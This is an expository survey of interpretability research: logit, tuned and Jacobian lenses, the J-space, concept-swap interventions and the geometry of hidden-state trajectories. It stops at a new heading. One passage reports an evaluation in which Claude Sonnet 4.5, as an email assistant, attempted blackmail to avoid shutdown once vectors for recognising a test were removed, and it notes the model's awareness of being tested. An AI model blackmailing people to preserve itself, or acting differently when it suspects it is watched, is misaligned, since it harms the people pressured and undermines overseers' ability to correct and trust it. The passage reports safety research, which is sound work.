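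No single steering vector can move every day of the week forward by one, because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, and the seven steps around the ring add up to zero. A rotation of the plane can do it, and rotation is still a linear operation because it multiplies the hidden state's two coordinates in that plane by a matrix. Calendar concepts thus have a linear readout but no shared offset, whereas a concept such as gender has both. The experiments with Llama 3.1 suggest that the model doesn't perform this rotation when it counts months, but the line-breaking heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do rotate a curve to make their comparison.

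## Reading intermediate layers as words, 2020 to 2026

A *lens* translates a hidden state from the middle of a model into a ranked list of tokens from the model's vocabulary. Researchers have to choose a concept, such as the day of the week or the truth of a statement, before they train a probe. They can use a lens without choosing one, so it can turn up words that nobody thought to look for.

### The logit lens

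The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist proposed the first lens in 2020. A model normally multiplies a hidden state by the unembedding only after the last layer. The *logit lens* does this after an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding and norm is the rescaling step that comes just before it. The result is the prediction the model would make if all the layers after $\ell$ added nothing.

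*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on Hugging Face, gives an example from a small Gemma 3 model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". From layer 15, the top tokens are possible continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The prompt does not contain the word "spider", so the model seems to infer it as a step toward "eight".

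Each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing it, so late hidden states already resemble the final one. But the logit lens often gives gibberish in early layers. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) that only the last layers have to store concepts along the directions that the unembedding reads. An earlier layer can use whatever directions suit the next calculation, and later layers can rotate, stretch and mix them. They also cite evidence that the logit lens is biased towards certain tokens and fails completely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

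### How far directions turn

In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) measured this turning for 17 concepts, such as formality and credibility, in 29 models. For each concept, Henry used two matched groups of sentences, one that expresses the concept and one that doesn't, and took the difference between their mean activations as the concept's direction at each layer. Henry then found ranges of layers around the points where the groups were furthest apart, and compared the concept's direction at the start and end of each range.

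The average cosine was 0.285, which corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. In 15% of cases the cosine was below 0.1, so the two directions were almost perpendicular. If estimation error were the only source of difference, the cosine would have been about 0.970. A probe trained at one layer may therefore fail a few layers later, even if the concept is still present.

These cosines could reflect the same content moving to a new direction, or a change in the content itself. For example, early layers might separate formal from informal sentences by their vocabulary, and later layers by their overall tone. Henry estimated each layer's direction separately, so the measurements can't distinguish these cases. A lens can correct for a change of direction, but it can't recover content that a layer has not yet computed.

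### The tuned lens

Belrose, who also led the work on LEACE, introduced the *tuned lens* with other colleagues in 2023. It adds a trained correction for each layer:

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)\big).$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the constant vector $b_\ell$ to minimize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final probabilities $p$ and the lens's probabilities $q$. This divergence, $\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$, is 0 when $p$ and $q$ are identical.

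The correct answer often appears at an earlier layer in the tuned lens than in the logit lens. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites this as evidence that factual information emerges earlier in the network than the logit lens suggests. But the tuned lens's correction is trained only to match the model's output, so the correction itself can learn to get from the question to the answer, just as a probe can learn its task.

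Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found evidence of this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. They number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of a model's depth. In one prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out "Mars" to answer "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards and ranked "Mars" lower. The logit lens gave only fragments of words below layer 58, then "Mars", and then "red".

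In the first third of the network, the matrix $A_\ell$ left hidden states almost unchanged, and nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage in predicting the output came from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. The tuned lens's better predictions at these layers therefore reveal little about the particular text.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues replaced the trained correction with a measurement. Suppose we change the hidden state at position $t$ in layer $\ell$ very slightly and let the rest of the model run. The final hidden states change at that position and at later ones, because attention carries information forward. For tiny changes, the effect is proportional to the change, and a matrix of derivatives called the *Jacobian* describes it. The Jacobian differs from one text to another, so they averaged it over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each:

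$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

This gives one square matrix per layer. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, uses it in place of all the remaining layers:

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged.

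A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose the layers after $\ell$ give every hidden state a quarter turn anticlockwise, so that $(x,y)$ becomes $(-y,x)$. The Jacobian is then the same for every text:

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Take the hidden state $h=(2,1)$, for which $Jh=(-1,2)$, and a vocabulary of two tokens. We can leave out norm, since shrinking or stretching the vector does not change which token wins:

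| Token | Row of the unembedding | Logit lens score | J-lens score |
|---|---|---|---|
| chair | (1, 0) | 2 | −1 |
| spider | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |

The logit lens ranks "chair" first. The J-lens ranks "spider" first, which is correct, because the model's own final state is also (−1, 2).

Real layers transform the state differently in different texts. If they turned it by 60 degrees in half of all texts and by 120 degrees in the other half, the average would be 0.87 times a quarter turn, and "spider" would still score highest. But if they turned it by 90 degrees anticlockwise in one half and 90 degrees clockwise in the other, the average would be zero and the lens would find nothing, even though the model used the information in every text.

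Using derivatives also makes the lens less likely to show the answer before the model has computed it. Suppose a hidden state contains either one unit of "spider" or none, and a later layer adds "eight" whenever there is more than half a unit of "spider". The two always occur together, so a trained correction learns to turn "spider" into "eight". But increasing "spider" from 0 to 0.01, or from 1 to 1.01, doesn't change the amount of "eight", so the derivative from "spider" to "eight" is zero. A small increase in "spider" can persist to the end of the residual stream, so the J-lens still reads "spider". Real layers respond more smoothly, so the J-lens separates the two less cleanly.

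Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these words more reliably than the logit lens on every set, though only slightly on two-step questions. The tuned lens came last. The J-lens needed as few as ten passages to beat both. However, the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token, and the J-lens was worst.

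The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens can be small in other models too. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares the two on Minerva-7B, using prompts in which the model seems to suppress information it has. In the middle layers, the J-lens detected suppression in 25 prompts and the logit lens in 21. In the early layers, each found cases that the other missed, which suggests that the differences there are noise.

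### From noise to concepts to the next token

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens's top tokens are mostly noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92 they often name abstract concepts, and in the last few layers they switch to the next token.

One experiment shows the last two stages. The researchers asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of the word "crookedly", the J-lens gave "fruit", "thinking" and "orange" at intermediate layers. In the final layers it gave "edly", the token the model was about to write.

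The directions also change with depth. Each token has a *J-lens vector* at each layer, the token's row in the matrix $W_U J_\ell$. In early layers these vectors are nearly perpendicular to the corresponding rows of the unembedding. The average cosine rises to about 0.7 between layers 38 and 58, and approaches 1 at the end. This supports Henry's finding without using pairs of contrasting sentences. The early values are harder to interpret because the J-lens vectors there lie in a small part of the space.

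The noise in early layers might come from the lens rather than the model, so Gurnee and colleagues used another method to look for a change near layer 38. In 40 ordinary sentences, they replaced the embedding of a country's name with a blend of two countries' embeddings, such as 70% of one and 30% of the other. In early layers, the hidden state lay between the states for the two countries, roughly in proportion to the blend. From about layer 38, it lay close to one or the other. This measurement doesn't use the J-lens, so something in the model does change at that depth.

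The earlier layers may still contain readable concepts. The R-lens, which Blank and colleagues introduced in 2026, changes the rules for calculating derivatives without changing the model. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reports that the R-lens produces far fewer incoherent tokens in those layers and finds some concepts that the J-lens never does. At least some of the noise therefore seems to come from the J-lens.

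### Swapping the middle step

To test whether the model uses the words that the lens lists, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one intermediate concept for another. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and "spider" appears in the J-lens at intermediate layers. Let $V$ be the matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". The swap is

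$$c=V^{\dagger}h,\qquad h\leftarrow h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big).$$

The pseudoinverse of $V$, written $V^{\dagger}$, gives the two numbers in $c$, which measure how much of each vector the hidden state contains. Here $\sigma$ swaps those two numbers, and the part of the hidden state perpendicular to both vectors stays the same. After the swap, the model answers "6".

Across 50 two-step factual questions, swapping the middle term made the corresponding new answer the most likely output in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This swap took effect about 17% earlier in the model's depth than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model uses the middle term before it has computed the answer. If the swap worked because the vector for "ant" already contains some "6", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

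In longer calculations, intermediate results can appear in sequence across the layers. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the J-lens on Opus 4.5 ranked 21 highest at around layer 71, then 42 about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, only in the last layers.

The researchers also tested whether different calculations use the same vector. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred when the original word was only weakly present in the J-lens, so the model may have stored those concepts along other directions.

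### The J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than a hidden state has dimensions, so some combination of J-lens vectors can usually reproduce any hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time. They define the *J-space* as all points reachable by adding positive multiples of at most $k$ J-lens vectors.

Despite its name, the J-space is not a subspace like those that erasure methods remove. If three J-lens vectors lie in a plane, each 120 degrees from the next, the J-space with $k=1$ consists of three rays from the origin. With $k=2$, it also includes the wedges between them and so fills the plane. The choice of $k$ thus determines which part of a hidden state lies in the J-space.

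They call this choice somewhat arbitrary, and used values from 10 to 25 in different experiments. The upper value has some support, since in the middle layers a median of about 25 J-lens vectors improved the reconstruction of a hidden state more than random directions did. Together, those vectors explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained.

This small part still has a large effect on the model's answers. The researchers estimated the direction of each middle term from other prompts that implied it, without using the J-lens. They then split that direction into a part inside the J-space, which held about 10 to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they prevented the J-space from changing in response, swapping the remainder worked in 6% of trials.

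The J-lens selects directions for their effect on output, so we should expect its vectors to influence what the model writes. The trials in which they also influence an answer that never mentions the intermediate concept are better evidence that the model uses the J-space in its calculations, because we have less reason to expect that effect.

### What continues without the J-space

To test how much the model depends on the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position across a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was already likely to write. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell nearly to zero, but scores on multiple-choice exams and sentiment classification hardly changed. Accuracy on math problems fell less when the model could write out its reasoning, presumably because the text then held the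 intermediate results.

A more precise test used eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", Sonnet 4.5 identified a Spanish passage as French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

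The same division appeared with character counts, which Claude 3.5 Haiku represents along a curve. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with a fixed line width, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. A representation can therefore guide the model's behaviour without appearing in the lens.

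In another test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens as the model read the emails. It normally attempted blackmail in none of 180 trials, but did so in 13 of 180 after the researchers removed a group of these vectors. It described the situation as a test in 71% of trials before the removal and 3% after. Removing the vectors also makes the model less likely to write those words, which could affect the rest of its reasoning. The experiment doesn't separate that effect from a loss of its recognition that the situation was a test.

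Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the *global workspace* proposed by a neuroscience theory in which information becomes consciously accessible when many brain processes can use it. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the research, according to its summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026). According to *J-Space*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache see strong evidence of information available for many uses, and preliminary signs of self-monitoring. They also point out that the J-space is a set of directions in shared units, whereas the brain has dedicated neurons with long-range connections.

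Tests on other models have had mixed results. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies models that run the same layers several times. Asking these models to think of a concept did not make that concept rank higher in the lens than matched control words. The blog post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports an unsuccessful attempt on a much older model. The properties of the J-space in Claude may therefore depend on a model's size, design or training.

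### Concepts without a token

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can't directly show a concept whose name takes several tokens. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as separate words, "prompt" and "injection", and the researcher has to connect them. Gurnee and colleagues propose vectors for longer phrases, and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) also addresses this problem. Even with a larger vocabulary, a list of words doesn't show how the words relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a question about a spider's legs or from a story about eight spiders.

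The J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey aims to reduce the noise in the average instead. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method sorts each layer's hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and combines the eight averages with positive or negative weights. Ayonrinde and Lindsey chose the weights to make the lens reveal the middle terms of known questions. This improved its readings but required labelled examples, which the J-lens does not need.

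Pictures may reveal concepts that lists of tokens miss. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, studied models that produce both text and images. They asked questions such as "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?", took the hidden state for "animal", and inserted it in place of the one for "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing". In five models, at least two thirds of the questions produced a picture of the unnamed object, which is an elephant in this example. The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses ranked the object's name among their top ten words for at most 4 of the 16 questions per model.

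The comparison is less one-sided than it looks. In three of the five models, Braun and colleagues took the hidden state from the first third of the network, where the J-lens is usually unreliable. They also inserted it at an early layer, so the remaining layers could have worked out "elephant" from "biggest land animal" while preparing the picture. Much the same objection applies to the tuned lens.

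### English-like states in other languages

Researchers also use lenses to study whether a multilingual model passes through one language while answering in another. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"). The model answered 大 ("big"), but the English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in the J-lens at intermediate layers. Swapping them for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to 长 ("long"). Wendler and colleagues had earlier found English-like intermediate states in models processing other languages.

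The J-lens can rank an English word first even if the model hasn't translated the question into English. Suppose the first number in a hidden state represents bigness and the second represents language, with positive values for English. If the J-lens vector for "big" is (1.2, 0.3) and the one for 大 is (1, −0.3), a language-neutral state of (1, 0) gives them scores of 1.2 and 1. The English word ranks first only because its vector has a larger first number.

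The swap is compatible with this account because exchanging "big" for "long" also exchanges the meaning that the English and Chinese words share. The word "Chinese" also appeared in the J-lens. The model may therefore keep the meaning separate from the language of the answer and combine the two in later layers. That would fit the finding that language and other separable concepts have nearly perpendicular directions in the unembedding.

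### Changes of state

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* that models do not always work through a problem one step at a time as depth increases, although the arithmetic example suggests they do. Their texts list the contents of seven boxes and then describe changes, such as adding a watch to one box, taking a jar out of another or moving an apple between two. The model has to complete a final sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

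To test whether a model updates its record of all the boxes as it reads, Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on CodeLlama-13B's hidden state at the final "the". One set of probes predicted which box each object was in. Their accuracy on objects mentioned in the text stayed below 0.3, with chance at about 0.12. Another set predicted only whether an object was in the box being asked about, and reached nearly 0.9, with chance at 0.5. The state before the answer therefore contains that box's contents, but little linearly readable information about the other boxes.

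Probes for that one box's earlier contents gave no sign that the model updates the box layer by layer. If it did, the earlier contents should be easiest to read in earlier layers and the final contents in later ones, but the probes showed no such order, regardless of the number of changes. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant objects from the text in parallel once the question makes clear which box matters.

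Linear probes found the Othello model's board only after researchers changed the labels, so the probes used here could likewise miss a sequence of box contents that exists in another form. However, interventions on attention heads support the idea that the model retrieves objects directly from the text. For objects in the opening list and objects added later, some heads passed along an object's position in the text, and others used that position to find the object's name.

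This also suggests why the box task differs from arithmetic. The text about the boxes names every object that could be an answer, so the model can copy one. But 21 appears nowhere in "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", so the model has to compute it before doubling it. Tang and colleagues give a similar reason for the contrast with earlier work, in which small models trained on sequences of rearrangements did combine them layer by layer.

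Removing an object requires more than copying. The model marks the object with a tag that makes its name less likely as an answer, but the tag suppresses the name for every box, not just one. Tang and colleagues used this side effect to predict new kinds of mistakes, confirmed them in the model's answers, and partly corrected them by cancelling the tag.

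## Measuring the path of hidden states, 2022 to 2026

A model's hidden states form a grid, with one state for each token at each layer. Researchers can trace a path, or *trajectory*, through this grid by following one token from layer to layer or by staying at one layer and moving from token to token. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) calls the first kind of path *vertical* and the second *horizontal*. A vertical step is what one layer adds to the residual stream. A horizontal step is the difference between the states that one layer computes for two neighbouring tokens.

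The same measures apply to both kinds of path. For points $x_1, x_2, \dots$ with average $\bar x$, the steps are $v_k=x_{k+1}-x_k$, and

$$\text{step length}=\|v_k\|,\qquad \text{turning angle}=\arccos\frac{v_k\cdot v_{k+1}}{\|v_k\|\,\|v_{k+1}\|},\qquad \text{distance to the centre}=\|x_k-\bar x\| .$$

A path through the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) has steps (1, 0) and (0, 1), so both steps have length 1 and the turning angle is 90 degrees. The centre of the points is (⅔, ⅓), and they lie 0.75, 0.47 and 0.75 from it. Turning angles are 0 degrees along a straight path and 180 degrees where a path doubles back.

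### Straightening a sentence

Some neuroscientists think that the visual system transforms successive video frames so that they follow a straighter path, which makes the next frame easier to extrapolate. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, tested the same idea on language models. They ran 8,408 English sentences through the 48-layer version of GPT-2, measured the average angle at which the path turns from token to token within each layer, and compared the layers.

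The angle fell by roughly ten degrees from the first layer to the middle ones, then partly rose again for many sentences. An untrained copy of the model showed no such change. The fall was larger in larger models. It was minimal in a model trained on one million words and levelled off at about 100 million words. Sentences that GPT-2 completed had straighter paths than the human originals, and sentences with less predictable words had slightly more curved paths.

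The paths were straighter only in a relative sense, because the average angle between consecutive steps stayed above 100 degrees in every layer. If the states were independent random points, the average would be about 120 degrees, not 90, because consecutive steps share a point, and a step towards an outlying point tends to be followed by a step back.

This matters because each state contains a lot about its own token. Suppose a state is the sum of a part specific to the current word, with squared length $\sigma^2$, and a context part that takes an independent random step of squared length $s^2$ at each word. The typical cosine between successive steps is then

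$$\frac{-\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2+s^2}.$$

With $s=0$ this gives 120 degrees, and with $s^2=\sigma^2$ it gives about 109. A layer could therefore straighten a sentence's path just by storing less about the current word and more about the context, even if the context moved in random directions. Hosseini and Fedorenko mention a related possibility, that predicting text favors slowly changing information and so straightens the path only indirectly.

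It is also hard to see how a model could extrapolate along such a path. When steps are equally long, repeating the last step predicts the next point better than staying put only if the path turns by less than 60 degrees. In the three-point example, repeating the first step leads to (2, 0), which is 1.41 from the true point (1, 1), while staying at (1, 0) gives an error of 1. The path could still be much straighter within a smaller subspace that the model uses for prediction.

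In *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026) used GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B to test whether curvature affects the output, which Hosseini and Fedorenko had not tested. They measured the model's uncertainty about the next token by its *entropy*, $-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, which is 0 bits for a certain prediction and 1 bit for a choice between two equally likely tokens. The correlation between entropy and the average of the last three turning angles was at most about 0.15, which accounts for around 2% of the variance. In the straightest layers, vector length and step length predicted entropy less well than curvature did.

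In the intervention, they shifted a token's state in a middle layer by a fifth of the distance to the next token's state, in 300 random directions. When they drew the directions from the whole space, or from the main axes along which hidden states vary, changes in curvature had no reliable relation to changes in entropy. When they drew them from the path's recent steps, shifts that bent the path more also made the model less certain. This shows that the directions of recent movement affect the output. It is weaker evidence that curvature itself does, because those directions also contain what the last few words contributed, and a shift along them changes that content as well as the angle.

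King and colleagues also trained small models with a penalty on curvature. The models' predictions became slightly more certain, and their error stayed about the same.

*Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) reports that paths straighten briefly at the last word of a sentence, both across tokens and across layers, and that the longest steps between tokens come just after that word. *The human language processing system straightens natural speech* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of straightening in people too. In brain scans of people listening to speech, response paths were most curved in lower auditory areas and straighter further up the hierarchy.

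### A bundle of paths through the layers

In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied vertical paths. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token pieces, ran them through a 24-layer GPT-2 with 1,024-dimensional states, and followed the last token of each piece. The paths formed a tight bundle instead of spreading through the space.

To find out how many dimensions matter, they kept only the strongest $K$ directions after each layer and compared the model's predictions with the originals. With 256 directions, the KL divergence between the two was about 10% of the divergence between predictions for two unrelated texts. The directions rotate from layer to layer, so the paths follow a curved surface of about 256 dimensions, and no fixed subspace with a quarter of the model's dimensions would contain them.

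They approximated the movement from layer $t$ to layer $t+\tau$ by a rotation and a stretch, plus noise:

$$x(t+\tau)=R(t+\tau)\,\Lambda(t,\tau)\,R(t)^{\top}x(t)+w(t,\tau).$$

The columns of $R(t)$ are the main axes of the whole bundle at layer $t$, and $\Lambda$ contains the bundle's stretch factor along each axis. For a two-dimensional example, suppose the axes at layer $t$ are the standard coordinate axes, the bundle doubles in width along the first, and both axes then turn 90 degrees counterclockwise. The stretch moves the point (3, 1) to (6, 1), and the turn moves it to (−1, 6). The noise $w$ covers everything that depends on the particular text. It is approximately normal, with a variance of $0.64\,e^{0.18(t+\tau)}$ per coordinate, which grows by about 20% per layer.

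A linear classifier could barely tell predicted positions from true ones (46 to 61% accuracy, with chance at 50%). This agreement is partly built in, because $R$ and $\Lambda$ come from the true positions at both layers. The predicted cloud therefore has exactly the same main axes as the true cloud and the same spread along them, even if individual points are in the wrong places. The equation describes the path of the bundle as a whole, and Sarfati and colleagues suggest that meaning lies in the individual deviations, which the equation treats as noise.

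Their controls show that training produces this kind of movement. In an untrained model, the paths were straight and nearly parallel, and the noise did not follow the formula. When they reset only layers 13 to 24, the paths stopped advancing at layer 12 and only diffused after that. Sequences of random tokens followed a similar route to real text, but a linear classifier could separate the two at every layer. Llama 2, Mistral and Llama 3.2 showed the same general pattern, except for an unexplained jump at the last layer in Mistral and Llama 3.2.

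The stretching can also distort other measures. Vectors in the residual stream tend to get longer with depth, so step lengths and distances can grow even if the arrangement of the points stays the same. The "convergence index" in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) has this problem. It is the average distance between texts from different categories minus the average distance within a category. If those distances are 1.5 and 1, the index is 0.5. Doubling every vector raises it to 1, although the categories are no better separated.

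Pandey and colleagues gave 150 short prompts to three small models and report that prompts about the same category converge in the middle and late layers. They also found average turning angles of 41 to 48 degrees for reasoning and analogies, compared with 15 to 18 degrees for simple variations in wording, such as "cat" and "a cat". They used these controls:

| Control | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
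| random category labels | that any grouping of the prompts would seem to converge |
| an untrained model | that the architecture alone produces the pattern |
| shuffled layers | that the order of the layers is irrelevant |

All the effects vanished under the shuffled-layer and untrained-model controls. But shuffling the layers makes any gradual path jagged, so this control cannot show that turning angles measure task difficulty. None of the three controls corrects for vector length in a trained model, but dividing the index by the average distance at each layer would.

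### Classifying answers from displacements

If the path reflects how a model processes an answer, it might show whether the answer is right. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) first tried simple measures such as step length and turning angle. These predicted correctness on some question sets but not consistently, so the researchers trained a classifier instead.

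The classifier receives a question with one candidate answer. For each token $t$ and layer $\ell$, it gets the displacement

$$d_{t,\ell}=h_{t,\ell+1}-h_{t,\ell},$$

and a small recurrent network reads all of these in order, token by token, and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The reasoning behind it is that hidden states carry a lot of persistent information about which words are present, so subtracting one layer from the next should leave mainly what the model is doing with them. The classifier should then depend less on vocabulary than a probe does, and transfer better to new kinds of questions.

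They trained it on one set of questions at a time and tested it on the others, with Llama 3.1 8B as the main model. The baseline was a linear probe on the middle layer. Displacements transferred better than the probe for all eight training sets, by 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points. For three of these sets, they also trained the same recurrent network on the hidden states themselves. The average accuracies on the question sets not used for training were:

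| Trained on | Linear probe (%) | Network on hidden states (%) | Network on displacements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 70.5 | 83.6 | 79.3 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 71.0 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| OpenBookQA (science with a stated fact) | 65.1 | 69.9 | 76.8 |

Hidden states did better than displacements on two of the three sets. Most of the advantage over the probe therefore seems to come from giving a more flexible classifier many layers and tokens, rather than from the subtraction. Other tests support this. The network trained on ARC-Challenge scored 70.4% when given only the middle layer and 73.7% when given only the last token. A version that did not use the order of the displacements scored 73.2%.

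The evidence about vocabulary comes mainly from toxic language, where a good classifier must distinguish a hateful text from one that merely quotes an insult. On ToxiGen, a test set of implicit hate speech, displacements did better than hidden states in three of four models, but only by 0.4 to 2.2 points, and they did worse in the fourth. A displacement also depends partly on vocabulary, since the first layer computes its update largely from the token itself.

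The classifier scored 96.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, after training on ARC-Challenge, but only 85.1% after training on BoolQ itself. This result is hard to reconcile with a general signature of truth. In the abstract, Damirchi and colleagues changed "geometric invariants" in an earlier version to "structural patterns" in the version published in July 2026.

### Movement during written reasoning

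Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measured how far the hidden states move as a model writes this reasoning. In a small Qwen3 model, the states moved more from token to token when the final answer was correct. This difference appeared mostly near the end of the reasoning and in the higher layers, and it was large for mathematics and physics but small for history and law. A Llama model not trained for long reasoning showed little difference in any subject.

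They combined both kinds of path into one score,

$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}W_{t,\ell}\,\big\|h_t^{\ell}-h_{t-1}^{\ell}\big\|,\qquad W_{t,\ell}\propto\exp\big\|h_t^{\ell}-h_t^{\ell-1}\big\| ,$$

where $T$ is the number of generated tokens and the weights over the $L$ layers add up to 1 for each token. The score is thus an average horizontal step length that favours the layers with long vertical steps. They leave out the embedding layer, where movement only reflects the change from one token to another. The exponential makes the weighting extreme. A layer whose update is 5 units longer than another's gets 148 times the weight, so the score may often depend on a single layer, and vector length affects both factors.

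Across five reasoning models, the score separated correct from incorrect answers best on mathematics problems. Answer length is a confound, because these models tend to write less on problems they get right, and the number of tokens was itself a competitive predictor. Furuya and Tanimura therefore compared answers of similar length from one Qwen3 model on one set of mathematics problems, and the score still predicted correctness. Length therefore isn't the whole explanation in this case, but differences in what the text contains could still explain the result. A failed attempt may lack the formulas and concluding phrases of a finished solution, and those tokens alone could produce longer steps.

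The current token can also produce patterns that look like properties of reasoning. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) reports an average cosine of about −0.4 between successive steps in more than 25,000 chains of reasoning by Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The value was similar in law, science, code and mathematics. Anderson calls this a universal oscillation and suggests that attention and MLP layers pull in opposite directions. But independent random points would give −0.5, so −0.4 is roughly what we would expect if each state depends heavily on its own token. The corresponding turning angle, 114 degrees, is within the range that Hosseini and Fedorenko found for ordinary sentences.

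Anderson's main claim is that scale reorganises reasoning differently in each field. Between the smaller and larger models, the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 501 to 274 for law but stayed at 501 for mathematics. The repeated value of 501 suggests that some limit in the measurement may have set it.

### Small perturbations

Jaca and colleagues asked how far a path changes if its starting point moves slightly. They added random vectors of a fixed small length to the embeddings of a prompt, let the model generate text from each version, and compared the horizontal paths. In a chaotic system, a small difference $\delta$ grows on average as

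$$\|\delta(t)\|\approx\|\delta(0)\|\,e^{\lambda t}$$

with a positive $\lambda$, while the paths stay within a bounded region. Jaca and colleagues report both strong sensitivity and bounded paths, and conclude that language models are chaotic. Within a single pass through the layers, attention and the MLPs amplified differences, while normalisation and the residual connections counteracted the growth.

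The paths separated in sudden jumps instead of smoothly. A simple explanation is that a tiny perturbation leaves the text unchanged until two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, when it can change which one the model picks. The model then continues from a different text. This makes outputs hard to reproduce exactly, but it is a different mechanism from the steady exponential growth in the formula.

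### Reading times

Readers slow down at unexpected words. Psychologists usually predict this delay from *surprisal*, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives the word. Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, tested whether the path adds anything. The measure fits a straight line through the states of the last three words and extends it by one step. By least squares, the predicted state is

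$$\hat h_t=\tfrac43h_{t-1}+\tfrac13h_{t-2}-\tfrac23h_{t-3},$$

and the *extrapolation error* is its distance from the actual state $h_t$.

Barenholtz computed this error at layer 6 of the smallest GPT-2 and compared it with about 845,000 reading times from 181 people who read ten stories. The error was almost unrelated to surprisal (a correlation of 0.044), so it measures something different. Compared with words low in both, words high in surprisal alone took about 4% longer to read, and words high in error alone took only 0.8% longer.

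Step length is an obvious confound for extrapolation error, because a long step tends to land far from any prediction. When both measures were included in the same statistical model, however, larger errors went with slower reading and longer steps with faster reading. The effect of the error was very small in this comparison (p = 0.012 despite the large number of observations). The results were clearer for sentences that mislead the reader, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell". With word length and frequency controlled for, extrapolation error improved predictions of reading time for these sentences, but surprisal did not. Readers may therefore be sensitive to the direction in which an interpretation is developing, although this direction explains little of their reading time on ordinary text.

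### People listing concepts

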